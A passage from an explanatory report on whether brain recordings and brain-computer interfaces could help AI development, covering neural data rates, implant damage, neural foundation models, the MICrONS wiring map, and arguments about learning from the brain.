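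The time needed to match the corpus therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as information:

| What counts | Bits per second | Time for one person to match the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 10 | 475,000 years |
| Spikes from 256 neurons | 2,560 | 1,900 years |
| Raw voltages from 256 electrodes | 123 million | 14 days |

The 14-day figure is a very poor estimate of useful data because most of the raw stream is noise or repetition. A video of television static takes up more storage than a film of the same length, since a computer can't compress randomness, but a network would learn nothing from training on it.

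The middle row uses a stricter measure. To find out how much information a neuron conveys, researchers present the same stimulus many times. They treat variation between repetitions as noise and count only the part of the response that depends on the stimulus. Zheng and Meister report that this gives about two bits per spike, or roughly 10 bits per second for a typical neuron in the cortex. Multiplying by 256 assumes that each electrode records one neuron and that no two neurons convey the same information, so 1,900 years is probably too optimistic.

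Information that an implant reads reliably may still be irrelevant. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist who strikes the same key slightly harder. An implant might well detect the extra force, but it does not change the text. The paper also suggests that people may not form new decisions any faster when a device records more signals. This matters for the enhancement route, because extra electrodes could improve only the reading of decisions.

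Much of the brain's other activity represents the outside world. The light-sensitive cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, but a developer who wants to know what a volunteer saw already has the picture. Similarly, the 200 bits per second that Paradromics reports from sheep came from the auditory cortex, which processes incoming sound, so the figure doesn't show that an implant could extract thoughts at that rate.

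The information that would make brain recordings worth collecting is in the processing between input and output, where the brain turns a billion bits of sensation into 10 bits of action each second. Zheng and Meister call the gap between those numbers perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. The arrow experiment captured a little of this processing. No one has measured how much of it an implant records per second, or how much would help a network, so the data budget doesn't show whether the training-data route would work. It does rule out replacing text with brain recordings as a source of ordinary facts and sentences.

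The same estimate is also an argument for reverse-engineering the brain. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The corpus above holds about 5,000 times as much. If people become competent adults on so little data, the brain must either learn very efficiently or get a very good starting point from its genes.

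The 4-gigabyte figure counts only what people can consciously take in, but children might also learn a lot from sights and sounds they never notice. According to the paper, this kind of learning needs few bits. Kittens raised among vertical stripes developed a different visual cortex, yet the change in the angles they saw amounts to only about two bits. The estimate is reasonable for simple statistics such as angles, but less convincing for learning what thousands of objects look like.

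### One electrode for every 84 million neurons

The objection that implants are too coarse rests on how few electrodes they have relative to the brain's 86 billion neurons. PC Gamer's *A new brain-computer interface from the co-founder of Neuralink* reports that the implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has 1,024 electrodes. That is one for every 84 million neurons. A rival company, Precision Neuroscience, has placed 4,096 electrodes on a human brain, but they sit on the surface, and there is still only one for every 21 million neurons.

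Speech implants show that this ratio can be misleading. The woman in the 2023 experiment produced 62 words per minute with 128 electrodes in two patches of cortex, each about 3 millimetres across. Willett and colleagues found neurons related to the jaw, larynx, lips and tongue mixed together in both patches, so a small sample of neurons was enough. Similarly, a poll of a thousand voters can predict an election well in a country of any size.

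But a small sample of neurons is enough only if it comes from the right part of the brain. Neuroscientists already knew roughly where to find the commands for speech, and they could match every recording to a sentence. Judgement and planning probably involve many regions at once, and nobody can accurately label each moment of a volunteer's reasoning. Even for speech, the arrays in Broca's area failed, which shows that an educated guess about location can easily be wrong. The objection is therefore mistaken about speech, but it is still serious for the abilities that AI developers would most like to copy.

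### Damage from more electrodes

The obvious solution is to put in more electrodes, but each one injures the brain. Neuroscientists express the cost as the "butcher number", the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, a review, compares many devices:

| Device | Neurons destroyed per neuron recorded |
|---|---|
| Clinical arrays with 25 to 128 recording sites | 188 to 290 |
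| Thin probes with 384 recording sites, used in people | 6.5 to 8.7 |
| Carbon fibres | 1.6 to 4.3 |

One of the clinical arrays recorded 80 neurons and destroyed an estimated 23,040. The estimate is based on the volume of tissue near the electrodes, so it is less precise than a count of dead cells.

No one knows how much damage a brain can tolerate. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) assumes that a device should displace no more than 1% of the brain's volume, and describes this as a first guess. Applying the same limit to neurons would allow a device to destroy about 860 million. The device could record about 3 million neurons if it destroyed 288 for each one recorded, or roughly 540 million at the lowest ratio for carbon fibres, which is still less than 1% of the brain's neurons.

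Current implants are far below these limits, so the loss of neurons does not explain why they have only hundreds of electrodes. Other risks become serious well before these limits are reached. Dense implants could block enough blood vessels to cause a stroke. Scientific American notes that the brain's support cells can also form scar tissue around an array, which may weaken the signal or harm nearby neurons. More than 90% of the electrodes in the man's arrays were still detecting spikes after 19 months. But implanting the arrays took a five-hour operation, and they connect to the computers through sockets fixed to his skull.

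People who have lost the ability to speak have a good reason to accept these risks, while healthy volunteers would be taking them to improve a company's training data. For the foreseeable future, the best recordings will therefore come from a small number of patients, with electrodes placed where their treatment requires them.

### What wearable devices lose

Wearable devices avoid surgery, but a single neuron's spike is far too weak to detect through the skull. EEG picks up only activity that large groups of neurons produce together, and signals that are out of step tend to cancel out.

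Angle compares the problem to recording a football crowd. Microphones a few rows apart in the stands pick up different conversations, while microphones side by side in the car park pick up mostly the same roar. Angle is describing electrodes on the brain's surface, but the comparison applies even more strongly to electrodes outside the skull, so a headset with ten times as many sensors would not provide ten times as much information.

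The EEG experiment with AI-generated images allows a rough comparison. Its decoder extracted 0.29 bits per image from two seconds of recording, or 0.15 bits per second. That is about a thirtieth of the rate at which the man with the implant communicates. The comparison is a little unfair to EEG, because the volunteers had only two possible responses and so could convey at most one bit per image.

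Headsets are better suited to detecting signals that many neurons share, such as the response to an error or a general loss of attention. These signals are very unlikely to show how a person solved a problem.

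## Large models of neural activity

A language model usually improves when developers train it on more text, even if the new text comes from unrelated people. If brain recordings worked the same way, researchers could combine small datasets from many laboratories, and it would matter much less that each person can supply only a few hours of data. Several groups have tried this by training large models to predict neural activity, or to predict movements from it.

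### One core for many brains

Brain recordings from different animals don't share a common set of neurons. The seventh electrode in one monkey, for example, picks up neurons unrelated to those picked up by the seventh electrode in another. One common way to model several animals together is to split the network into a large core that all the animals share and a small readout for each animal. The core turns what an animal sees into general features, and the readout converts those features into the activity of that animal's neurons.

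Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a network like this for the visual cortex of mice. In simplified form, it predicts the response of neuron i to a video x as follows:

r̂<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> · f(x, p<sub>i</sub>)

f is the core, and p<sub>i</sub> is the part of the view that the neuron responds to. The core describes that part of the view with 512 numbers, and w<sub>i</sub> is a list of 512 weights that set how much each number matters to the neuron. Two smaller modules adjust for where the mouse is looking and for how fast it is running and how wide its pupils are.

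Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice, made while the animals watched natural videos. They then froze the core and fitted only the other modules to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of recordings from each. For comparison, they trained complete networks from scratch on each new mouse. They scored both kinds of network by the correlation between predicted and real responses, scaled so that 1 is the best score that noise allows.

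Networks with the shared core scored above 0.65 for every new mouse with less than 30 minutes of recordings, compared with more than an hour without it. The core also helped with kinds of stimulus absent from its training data, including drifting stripes, flashing dots and patterns of noise. For drifting stripes, networks with the core reached 0.55 using 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, while networks trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The core also improved predictions for the mouse whose brain was mapped in MICrONS, even though its recordings averaged only 42 minutes per session.

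This is the best evidence that pooling works. A core that had only memorised how neurons respond to particular scenes would not help with flashing dots, so it must have learned something general about mouse vision. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes that researchers analyse such models to find out what makes animal vision robust, and use the same methods in AI. But Wang and colleagues tested only whether the core could predict neurons' responses and anatomy, not whether it could do anything useful by itself, such as recognise objects. Their method also requires genetically modified animals and a hole in the skull for the microscope.

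### Predicting responses to films and stories

The closest human equivalent uses fMRI. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts how a person's brain will respond to a film, podcast or text. The team combined eight datasets containing 1,118 hours of scans from 720 people. They trained the model on only 452 hours of scans from 25 of those people and used the rest for testing.

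TRIBE v2 works in four steps:

1. Three existing AI models process the words, the sound and the pictures. Their weights stay fixed.
2. A transformer combines their internal activity over a window of 100 seconds.
3. An output layer for each person turns the result into predicted activity at 20,484 points on the cortex. A separate version covers deeper regions.
4. In about a tenth of the training examples, a general output layer replaces the personal one, so that the model can also make predictions for strangers.

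For people who were not in its training data, the model's predictions matched the group's average response better than most individuals' own scans did. In the dataset with the clearest signal, the predictions' correlation with the average was nearly 0.4, about twice that of a typical participant. After fine-tuning on at most an hour of scans from a new person, the model was two to four times as accurate as a linear model trained only on that person's data. It also reproduced textbook results, such as the location of a region that responds to faces.

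d'Ascoli and colleagues report a scaling curve as well. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the hours of training data per person, and showed no sign of levelling off:

score = a + b × log(hours)

Here a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, every doubling of the data adds the same amount, so going from 40 to 80 hours gains only as much as going from 10 to 20 but requires four times as many extra hours in the scanner.

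The team likens this to the scaling laws for AI, but it differs in two important ways. The extra hours came from the same four people, so the curve doesn't show how much a model gains from data on more people. The score also measures only how well the model predicts scans. To support the training-data route, a scaling law would have to show an AI model getting better at some useful task as the hours of brain data increased, and none of the pooled models has produced such a law.

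The team noticed that a model with such a long window could rely on slow drifts in the scanner signal, much as the classifiers in the EEG dispute had relied on the order of the pictures. They removed the drifts and reported the resulting scores, which were significantly lower but more trustworthy.

### Why other people's recordings help less than other people's text

TRIBE v2 and the mouse model start from a video or a sound, which is the same for every brain. Decoding for a BCI is harder because it starts from neural activity, which differs in every brain. *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (2023) showed that training one decoder on many recordings makes it more accurate. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale with a model called Neural Data Transformer 3 (NDT3).

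The team trained NDT3 on about 1,750 hours (which it rounds to 2,000) of spikes and the accompanying movements, recorded from more than 30 monkeys and humans. Unlike the mouse model, NDT3 has no separate layer for each individual. Each of its neural tokens contains the spike counts from up to 32 electrodes over 20 milliseconds.

On average, this training improved decoding across eight new datasets. But the advantage over a model trained from scratch disappeared once the new dataset contained about 1.5 hours of recordings. More data from that dataset still improved decoding after that point, so the models had not reached the limit of what could be decoded from the recordings.

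Ye and colleagues also compared different kinds of extra data, using test data mainly from one monkey. Every model had 1.5 hours of recordings from the test sessions.

| Extra training data | Model size (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hours from more than 10 other monkeys | 45 million | No improvement |
| 200 hours from the same monkey | 45 million | Small improvement |
| The full 1,750 hours | 45 million | Worse than with 200 hours |
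| The full 1,750 hours | 350 million | No better than with 200 hours from the same monkey |

Another experiment helps explain why. Recordings of the same monkey on other days are normally very useful to a decoder. When the team shuffled the order of the electrodes in the test recordings, those other days became no more useful than recordings from a different monkey. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in identifying which neuron is which. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary brain that has two neurons, one that fires for leftward movements and one for rightward movements. A short recording from this brain would show which is which, but data from a thousand other brains would not.

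It is unclear whether the data or the model's design limits how much NDT3 can learn from other brains. Some newer designs address the problem directly. *Brain-Conditioned Action Policies for Neural Motor Decoding* (2026) describes one, SPINT, which treats the neurons as an unordered set and identifies each one from a sample of its activity, so shuffling the electrodes should make no difference. *SPINT* (2025) reports that the model was most accurate on new days when it was trained on all the available days. That is encouraging for people who use an implant for years, but a test across days doesn't show that SPINT can learn more from other brains than NDT3 could.

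The quality of the recordings also matters. Jiang, Chen and colleagues found in *Data Heterogeneity Limits the Scaling Effect of Pretraining Neural Data Transformers* that models trained on as few as five well-chosen recording sessions predicted neural activity better than models trained on all 84. *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining* (2025) reports a "scaling collapse", in which adding neurons of mixed kinds makes a model worse, and avoids it by selecting the neurons whose activity is most regular. The need for selection doesn't rule out pooling data, since developers of language models also discard bad text, but it makes the number of hours in a dataset a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

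The latest results are mixed. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, concludes from recent work that scaling is more complicated for neural data than for language, largely because of differences between sessions and subjects. In *iBrain*, Chen, Wang and Yue (2026) pooled about 7,160 hours of recordings from electrodes in or on the brain and trained a model to reconstruct hidden parts of the signal. The model did better when trained on both spikes and the combined activity of many neurons than when trained on only one of them.

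Pooling data can help, but adding more hours does not reliably improve results. Across the eight new datasets, the larger version of NDT3 was not significantly better when trained on 1,750 hours of data than on 200, and both amounts are tiny by AI standards.

Some researchers have responded by turning to behavioural data. *NeuroPB* (2026) notes that neural datasets are expensive and inconsistent, so it first trains a model on large amounts of movement data, then uses what the model has learned to get more out of a small number of brain recordings. *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining* (November 2026) also pretrains on behaviour. Both papers reverse the training-data route, in which brain data is supposed to supply what behaviour leaves out.

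### How much data there is and who holds it

The collections behind these models are among the largest available:

| Model | What the devices recorded | Hours | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex (shared core) | Individual neurons, under a microscope | 15 | 8 mice |
| TRIBE v2 | fMRI | 1,118 | 720 people |
| NDT3 | Spikes | 1,750 | More than 30 monkeys and humans |
| iBrain | Combined activity of many neurons | 3,950 | Mainly people |
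| iBrain | Spikes | 3,209 | Various species |

By comparison, Whisper, the speech model in the brain-tuning experiments, learned from 680,000 hours of audio, about 95 times as much as iBrain contains. Neural datasets are also small when measured in tokens. NDT3 had about a billion neural tokens. *OmniMouse* (2026) reaches 150 billion with recordings from mice, which is a hundredth of a 15-trillion-token text corpus. This comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because a neural token and a word are very different.

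The collections also overlap with those used in other experiments, so adding them up would overstate how much data there is. The eight people who listened to 27 stories from *The Moth* provided data for both brain-tuning speech models and TRIBE v2. Data from the 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* were used in both the comparison of language models and the tests of TRIBE v2.

Implants that people use at home could become a much larger source of brain data. At his average speed of 56 words per minute, the man with ALS would have needed about 580 hours to produce his 1.96 million words. The four most heavily scanned people in the TRIBE v2 collection averaged 67 hours each. But the man's electrodes mostly record activity related to the movements of speech, and the words he produces are already available as text.

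*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh et al., 2026) divides the training data into two parts. Hospitals and universities produced the public datasets, some of them decades ago. Companies hold the rest, which comes from wearable and implanted devices. The startup Piramidal is working with the Cleveland Clinic to test a model that helps neurologists in intensive care, and the neurotechnology company Muse has put models into its EEG headbands.

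A developer who has access to a dataset may still lack permission to use it for some purposes. A patient who agreed to an epilepsy study ten years ago probably didn't expect the recordings to help train a commercial chatbot. Hanley and colleagues argue that brain data deserves stronger protection than text or images, and suggest that the rules should focus on stewardship and collective governance instead of ownership and copyright. Ye and colleagues raise the related concern that releasing NDT3 might let someone recover the original human recordings from the model's weights. They consider the risk low, partly because the model received only spike counts.

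### Synthetic brain data

If real recordings are scarce, a developer could use synthetic ones. Donoso points out that a model that predicts fMRI can generate large amounts of synthetic data at no additional cost, and cites 2025 work on vision that did so. The developer trains a predictor on real scans, gives it a million pictures that no volunteer has seen, and then trains an AI model to match the predicted responses.

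This can't produce new information about the brain. Let H be the facts about the human brain that a developer would like to learn, D the original recordings, and M whatever the predictor's components had learned from other data. The predictor calculates the synthetic responses, S, from D, M and the new pictures, without any further contact with a brain. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives:

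I(H; S) ≤ I(H; D, M)

I(H; S) is the amount that S reveals about H. The new pictures contain information about the world, but choosing them reveals nothing more about how a brain would respond to them. Suppose people's brains respond to snakes in an unusual way, and nobody in the original experiment saw a snake. The predictor will have to extrapolate, perhaps from responses to lizards and ropes, and even a million synthetic responses to snakes will only repeat that extrapolation.

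Synthetic data may still be useful, because the inequality limits how much information the data contains, not how easily a network can learn from it. A predictor can average out noise, and a cleaner target is easier to learn. TRIBE v2's predictions, for example, were closer to the group's average response than most real scans were. Synthetic responses could also act as a regulariser, a constraint that makes a network less likely to fit accidental details of its training data. A regulariser can improve performance on new examples without adding new information.

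But if the only benefit is regularisation, the target may not need to come from a brain. In the EEG dispute, random codes worked as well as features from the recordings. To check whether the brain data matters, a developer should therefore repeat the experiment with a predictor trained on shuffled scans.

TRIBE v2 would need another control because it predicts brain activity from the internal activity of three AI models, including one from the Llama family. An AI model trained to match TRIBE v2's synthetic scans would partly be learning from Llama indirectly. As a control, the developer could train a model on Llama's activity directly, an approach that worked about as well as using real scans in the brain-tuning experiments.

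Donoso also hopes that models will learn to predict fMRI from EEG, so that a cheap headset could approach the precision of a scanner. The same limit applies here, because deep brain regions contribute little to EEG. A model would mostly have to fill in what those regions typically do when the rest of the brain is in a similar state. That might be fine for many medical purposes, but it would be much less useful for detecting a particular rater's unusual reaction to a particular answer, which is the sort of hidden information the training-data route needs.

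### Does better AI lead to better BCIs, and back again?

Hanley and colleagues list AI training among the possible uses of large brain models. Since AI also improves BCIs, one could imagine a feedback loop in which better BCIs attract more users and produce more data, and that data improves AI further.

The evidence that AI improves BCIs is very strong. A better language model removed about a quarter of the word errors in the 2023 speech implant without changing the electrodes. *BrainWhisperer* builds a large, ready-made speech-recognition model into a decoder for implants because implant datasets are too small on their own. TRIBE v2 also depends on existing AI. Extracting features with the three AI models took a day on 128 graphics processors, whereas training the rest of the system took a day on one.

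It is less certain that better BCIs will produce much more data. This is plausible for headsets, which anyone can buy, but less so for implants, which require brain surgery, though they give much better recordings.

There is very little evidence that brain data improves AI, which is the last part of the loop. Brain-tuning improved some small speech models, but tuning them on a text model's activity gave similar gains, and image networks became slightly less accurate after training on brain recordings. The pooled models don't change this, since their developers tested them on predicting brain activity or inferring movements and perceptions from it.

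A little arithmetic shows why the weakest part matters so much. Suppose that an improvement in AI of size 1 comes back around the loop as a further improvement of size g. If g is less than 1, the total improvement is:

1 + g + g<sup>2</sup> + g<sup>3</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − g)

The loop would double the original improvement if g were 0.5, but add only about 1% if g were 0.01. In a simple model, g is the product of the strengths of the three parts, so it would be small if brain data had a negligible effect on AI, even if AI greatly improved BCIs. Nobody has measured g, but no experiment so far suggests that it is large.

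If BCIs improve mainly because AI does, the devices that could record useful data from millions of people may not exist until AI is already much more capable. By then, AI may have less to learn from that data, which would weaken the case that BCIs will bring AGI closer.

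## MICrONS and the attempt to learn the brain's methods

Working out how the brain learns could take far less data than training AI on brain recordings, because researchers have to discover a method only once. The biggest attempt so far is Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a $100 million programme that the US government began in 2016. It produced the most detailed wiring map yet of a piece of mammalian brain, but very little that AI developers use.

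### What the programme was for

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for MICrONS. According to its original programme page, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, the aim was to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain".

Intelligence analysts often have only one example of what they are looking for, such as a single picture or a record of one cyber attack. Image networks at the time needed hundreds of examples or more. People can learn from one. In *Teasing Out the Mysteries of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence* (Chiu, 2018), David Markowitz, who later managed the programme, gives the example of a person who has seen one Segway scooter and will recognise the next. Researchers call this ability one-shot learning, and IARPA wanted to copy it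 more than any other.

Jacob Vogelstein, the programme's first manager, explained the plan in Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. Neuroscientists already had general theories of how the brain interprets what it sees, but turning one into code requires millions of small choices. Vogelstein hoped that measurements of a real brain would replace the guesswork and leave only a few designs to try. David Mumford, a mathematician outside the programme, praised the mapping effort but was more sceptical that the results would transfer to artificial networks.

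### From a living mouse to a wiring map

Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, describe how teams at three institutions mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain:

1. In March 2018, scientists at Baylor College of Medicine filmed the visual cortex of a genetically engineered mouse whose neurons glow when active. The mouse watched about 84 minutes of video in each of 14 scans.
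2. At the Allen Institute in Seattle, a machine cut the same piece of brain into 27,972 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. People supervised it in shifts, day and night, for 12 days.
3. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices for six months and produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of images.
4. At Princeton, software lined up the images. Neural networks then traced each cell from slice to slice and marked the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.
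5. People corrected errors in the tracing and matched the neurons in the films to the neurons in the map.

The MICrONS results appeared in April 2025 in a set of papers in *Nature* and related journals. According to Princeton Engineering, more than 150 researchers at 22 institutions worked on the project.

| What the dataset contains | Number |
|---|---|
| Neurons with recorded activity | About 75,900 |
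| Neurons traced as separate cells | 84,035 |
| Synapses | 524 million |
| Neurons that experts matched by hand between film and map | 15,439 |
| Neurons whose outgoing fibres people have corrected | 1,433 |

The last row shows the map's main weakness. The software often loses track of axons, the thin fibres that carry a neuron's signals. Correcting one axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. At 500 edits per axon and 500 edits per week, one person would need about 1,600 years to correct the rest. Newer AI tools should make this vastly faster.

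The map shows that neurons responding to similar things tend to connect to each other, even across different layers and areas of the visual cortex. It also shows that some inhibitory neurons, which suppress the activity of other neurons, connect only to particular types of cell. Mariela Petkova, a Harvard biophysicist outside the project, told The New York Times (2025) that the brain is "a lot less messy than people thought".

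But a wiring rule doesn't specify how connections change during learning. The original plan was to record rodents while they learned visual tasks, but the mouse in the published dataset only watched videos, and the electron microscopes captured its wiring at a single moment, after its death. The data can show which neurons ended up connected, which is useful for testing theories of learning, but it can't show directly how experience changed those connections.

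### What reached AI

IARPA's fact sheet *MICrONS* (2022) claims that in mid-2019 the programme gave the first demonstration that "a neurally informed algorithm can outperform the state of the art", and that by the programme's end the teams had delivered algorithms that handled noise better. IARPA doesn't name the 2019 algorithm or the system it beat.

The claim about noise fits the IARPA-funded 2019 experiment in which mouse recordings made image networks more robust. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) reports a much smaller benefit against deliberate attacks. On a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white, an attacker typically had to change pixels by up to 0.0025 to fool an ordinary network and 0.0034 to fool the one trained with mouse data. The figure was 0.029 for a network with adversarial training, the standard defence.

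Li and colleagues hoped to discover why the mouse data helped, so that engineers could get the same benefit without mice. Five years later, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, largely managed this. Attias and colleagues noticed that the similarity scores from the mouse's visual cortex, which the original network had learned to match, closely followed a simple comparison of the pictures' pixels, with a correlation of 0.83. They replaced the mouse data with a rule:

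target = 1 if s > 0.8; −1 if s < −0.8; 0 otherwise

Here, s is the pixel similarity of two pictures, ranging from −1 to 1, and the target is how similar the network's internal activity for them should be. The rule trains the network to treat nearly identical pictures as the same and most other pairs as unrelated. Networks trained with it were about as robust as those trained with mouse data, and one kind of attack defeated both.

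This is how reverse-engineering is supposed to work. Recordings led to an observation, which led to a rule that now works without recordings. But the gain was small. Attias and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weaker than the best defences, and an engineer could have thought of such a simple rule without studying mice. The wiring map contributed nothing to the rule, since the original experiment used only recordings of activity.

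In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) used the MICrONS map to build small recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to each other and so can hold information for a while. They set the starting weights between units according to how similar the activity of the corresponding real neurons was, gave the units those neurons' positions, and penalised long connections. The three tasks were simple, such as judging the main direction of a noisy movement. One of the best versions scored between 88% and 98.5% on them, while several networks with less brain data stayed near chance on two.

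Ordinary recurrent networks can usually learn tasks like these, so scores near chance suggest that the comparison networks were poorly set up. The exact map did not seem to matter much, since performance was just as good when the team broke the link between each neuron's position and its starting weights. Performance fell when they redrew the individual weights at random from the same range of values, so the networks did benefit from some pattern in the mouse data. Whether that pattern would help a large network is unknown. *BioNIC* (2026) describes another experimental network, an image classifier whose structure is based on the same map.

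In the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*, John Ngai, whose agency helped pay for the project, asks whether learning how the brain learns can improve AI. He writes that the answer is now "closer to 'yes'", but he mostly describes how the map is likely to help AI in the future. No leading AI model is known to use a method from MICrONS. So far AI has contributed far more to the project than it has gained from it. Neural networks traced the cells and, in a 2025 model of mouse cortex, predicted their activity.

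### The case for learning from the brain

One failed bet doesn't show that the brain has nothing left to teach. Zador, Fellous and colleagues, in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), report the conclusions of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. They argue that most of the major ideas in AI began with findings about the brain. Besides the perceptron and image networks, their examples include temporal-difference learning, a method by which a program learns to predict rewards:

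δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the program predicts from its current situation onwards, r is the reward it receives next, and V(s′) is the reward it predicts after that. The number γ, usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the result was better than predicted and the program raises V(s). Neurons that release the chemical dopamine respond to rewards in much the same way.

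Zador and colleagues say that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the method independently, so the example does not show that engineers copied the brain. They also trace the attention mechanism in transformers to the brain's selective use of its resources, which is debatable, since engineers introduced it to improve machine translation. If engineers can find the brain's methods on their own, those methods are probably good ones, but brain research may not be necessary to find them.

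Their stronger argument is about what current AI lacks. They describe three gaps:

- AI can pass the bar exam, but no robot can clear a dinner table and wash the dishes.
- A model generally stops learning when its training ends, whereas a doctor learns from every patient.
- AI needs far more energy and data than a brain.

For the second gap, they suggest copying how the brain divides up memory. The hippocampus can store an event after one or a few exposures, while the cortex learns slowly from many events. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, which can then absorb them without losing what it has already learned. This theory is specific enough for an engineer to try, but neuroscientists have had it for decades, so a shortage of brain recordings isn't what is holding engineers back.

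Zador and colleagues also think the industry is betting too narrowly. Nearly all the money goes to transformers that learn from huge, fixed datasets on the same kind of chip. If that approach stops improving, there may be no alternative ready to replace it. They accept that larger models may well keep getting better, but present brain research as insurance against a plateau, whether in three years or fifteen. This argument works even if a plateau is unlikely. Many of the people at the workshop would benefit from more funding for such research, but the cost would be tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that industry spends on AI each year.

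As insurance for AGI, this research is useful only if current methods stall before they get there, and they have not stalled yet. For example, IARPA wanted to learn from the brain how to do one-shot learning. Today's models can often recognise an unfamiliar object after seeing one picture of it, an ability they acquired from much larger training datasets. ChatGPT came out more than four years after the mouse watched its videos in 2018, and by the time the map appeared, AI had overtaken much of the programme's original purpose. The brain still learns from far less data overall, but developers have been able to make up for that by using more.

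### The microprocessor test

The most serious doubt about MICrONS is whether neuroscientists could recognise the brain's methods even with perfect data. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers know exactly how it works. Enthusiasts had photographed its circuits and mapped all 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record everything. They treated the transistors as neurons and three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviour. Then they applied the standard methods of neuroscience:

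| Method | What it found | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the wiring map | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game and the rest affected only some games | No transistor is specialised for a game; each does a small part of a general calculation |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the picture | A few seemed to respond to the brightness of the last dot on the screen | None of the five they examined controlled brightness directly |
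| Summarising the activity of all the transistors | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The patterns were real but did not explain how the chip computes |

Nobody could have worked out from these results the basic cycle that engineering students learn early on, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not be enough to understand the brain without better methods of analysis.

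MICrONS collected the same two kinds of data, wiring and activity, from a far more complicated system, and its wiring data contain many errors. Its results so far, cell types and rules about which of them connect, are also the same sort that the study of the chip produced.

The comparison has limits, most of which Jonas and Kording point out. A chip and a brain are very different, and they tested the chip only while it started up three games. An experimenter who could make it repeat a single calculation might have learned much more. They also used classic methods. A neuroscientist with a good theory can look for specific evidence instead of hoping to find a pattern. And because a chip runs whatever program it is given, studying its wiring reveals little about *Donkey Kong*, whereas much of what a brain has learned is in its connections. The test is strong evidence that data alone won't reveal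 the brain's methods, but it doesn't show that they can't be discovered.

### Byrnes's argument

Building AGI may not require understanding the brain in that much detail. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes what a brain circuit does from how it does it. Evolution uses whatever works, so the mechanism may be hopelessly complicated. But if a circuit does something useful, Byrnes thinks people can work out what that is and write ordinary code that does the same.

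The best example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Scientists have known its wiring for decades and still can't fully explain how it works. But it produces a steady rhythm, and Byrnes points out that a programmer can do that with one line of code. He expects the same to be true of the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that handles most thinking. Its job is to predict what will happen and choose actions that bring rewards, so any trick it uses should make sense as a way of doing that job better.

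The argument works well for a rhythm because the circuit's purpose is obvious. It is less convincing for the abilities AI lacks. Engineers have known for decades that they want a system that can "learn quickly from a few examples", as the cortex does, but that description doesn't tell them how to build one. Byrnes admits that the expectation of brain-inspired AGI within a few decades is a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

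The argument helps supporters of brain-inspired AI because it makes the microprocessor test matter less than it seems to. An engineer can build a machine that adds numbers without knowing what each transistor in the MOS 6502 does. But the argument also weakens the case for programmes like MICrONS. If a rough idea of what the cortex does is enough, developers can get it from psychology and existing neuroscience, and have little need for a map of every synapse. Byrnes recommends combining knowledge of algorithms, neuroscience and psychology without trying to explain every spike. Neural recordings would then provide only occasional clues, and better recording devices would speed up AGI only if today's devices couldn't detect the missing clue.

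Byrnes also gives little weight to the brain's low energy use. In a comment below the post, Byrnes estimates that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on the local minimum wage. A brain uses around 20 watts, so that computer would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Greater efficiency would make AGI cheaper and more widely available, but AGI could arrive without it.

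### Whole brain emulation

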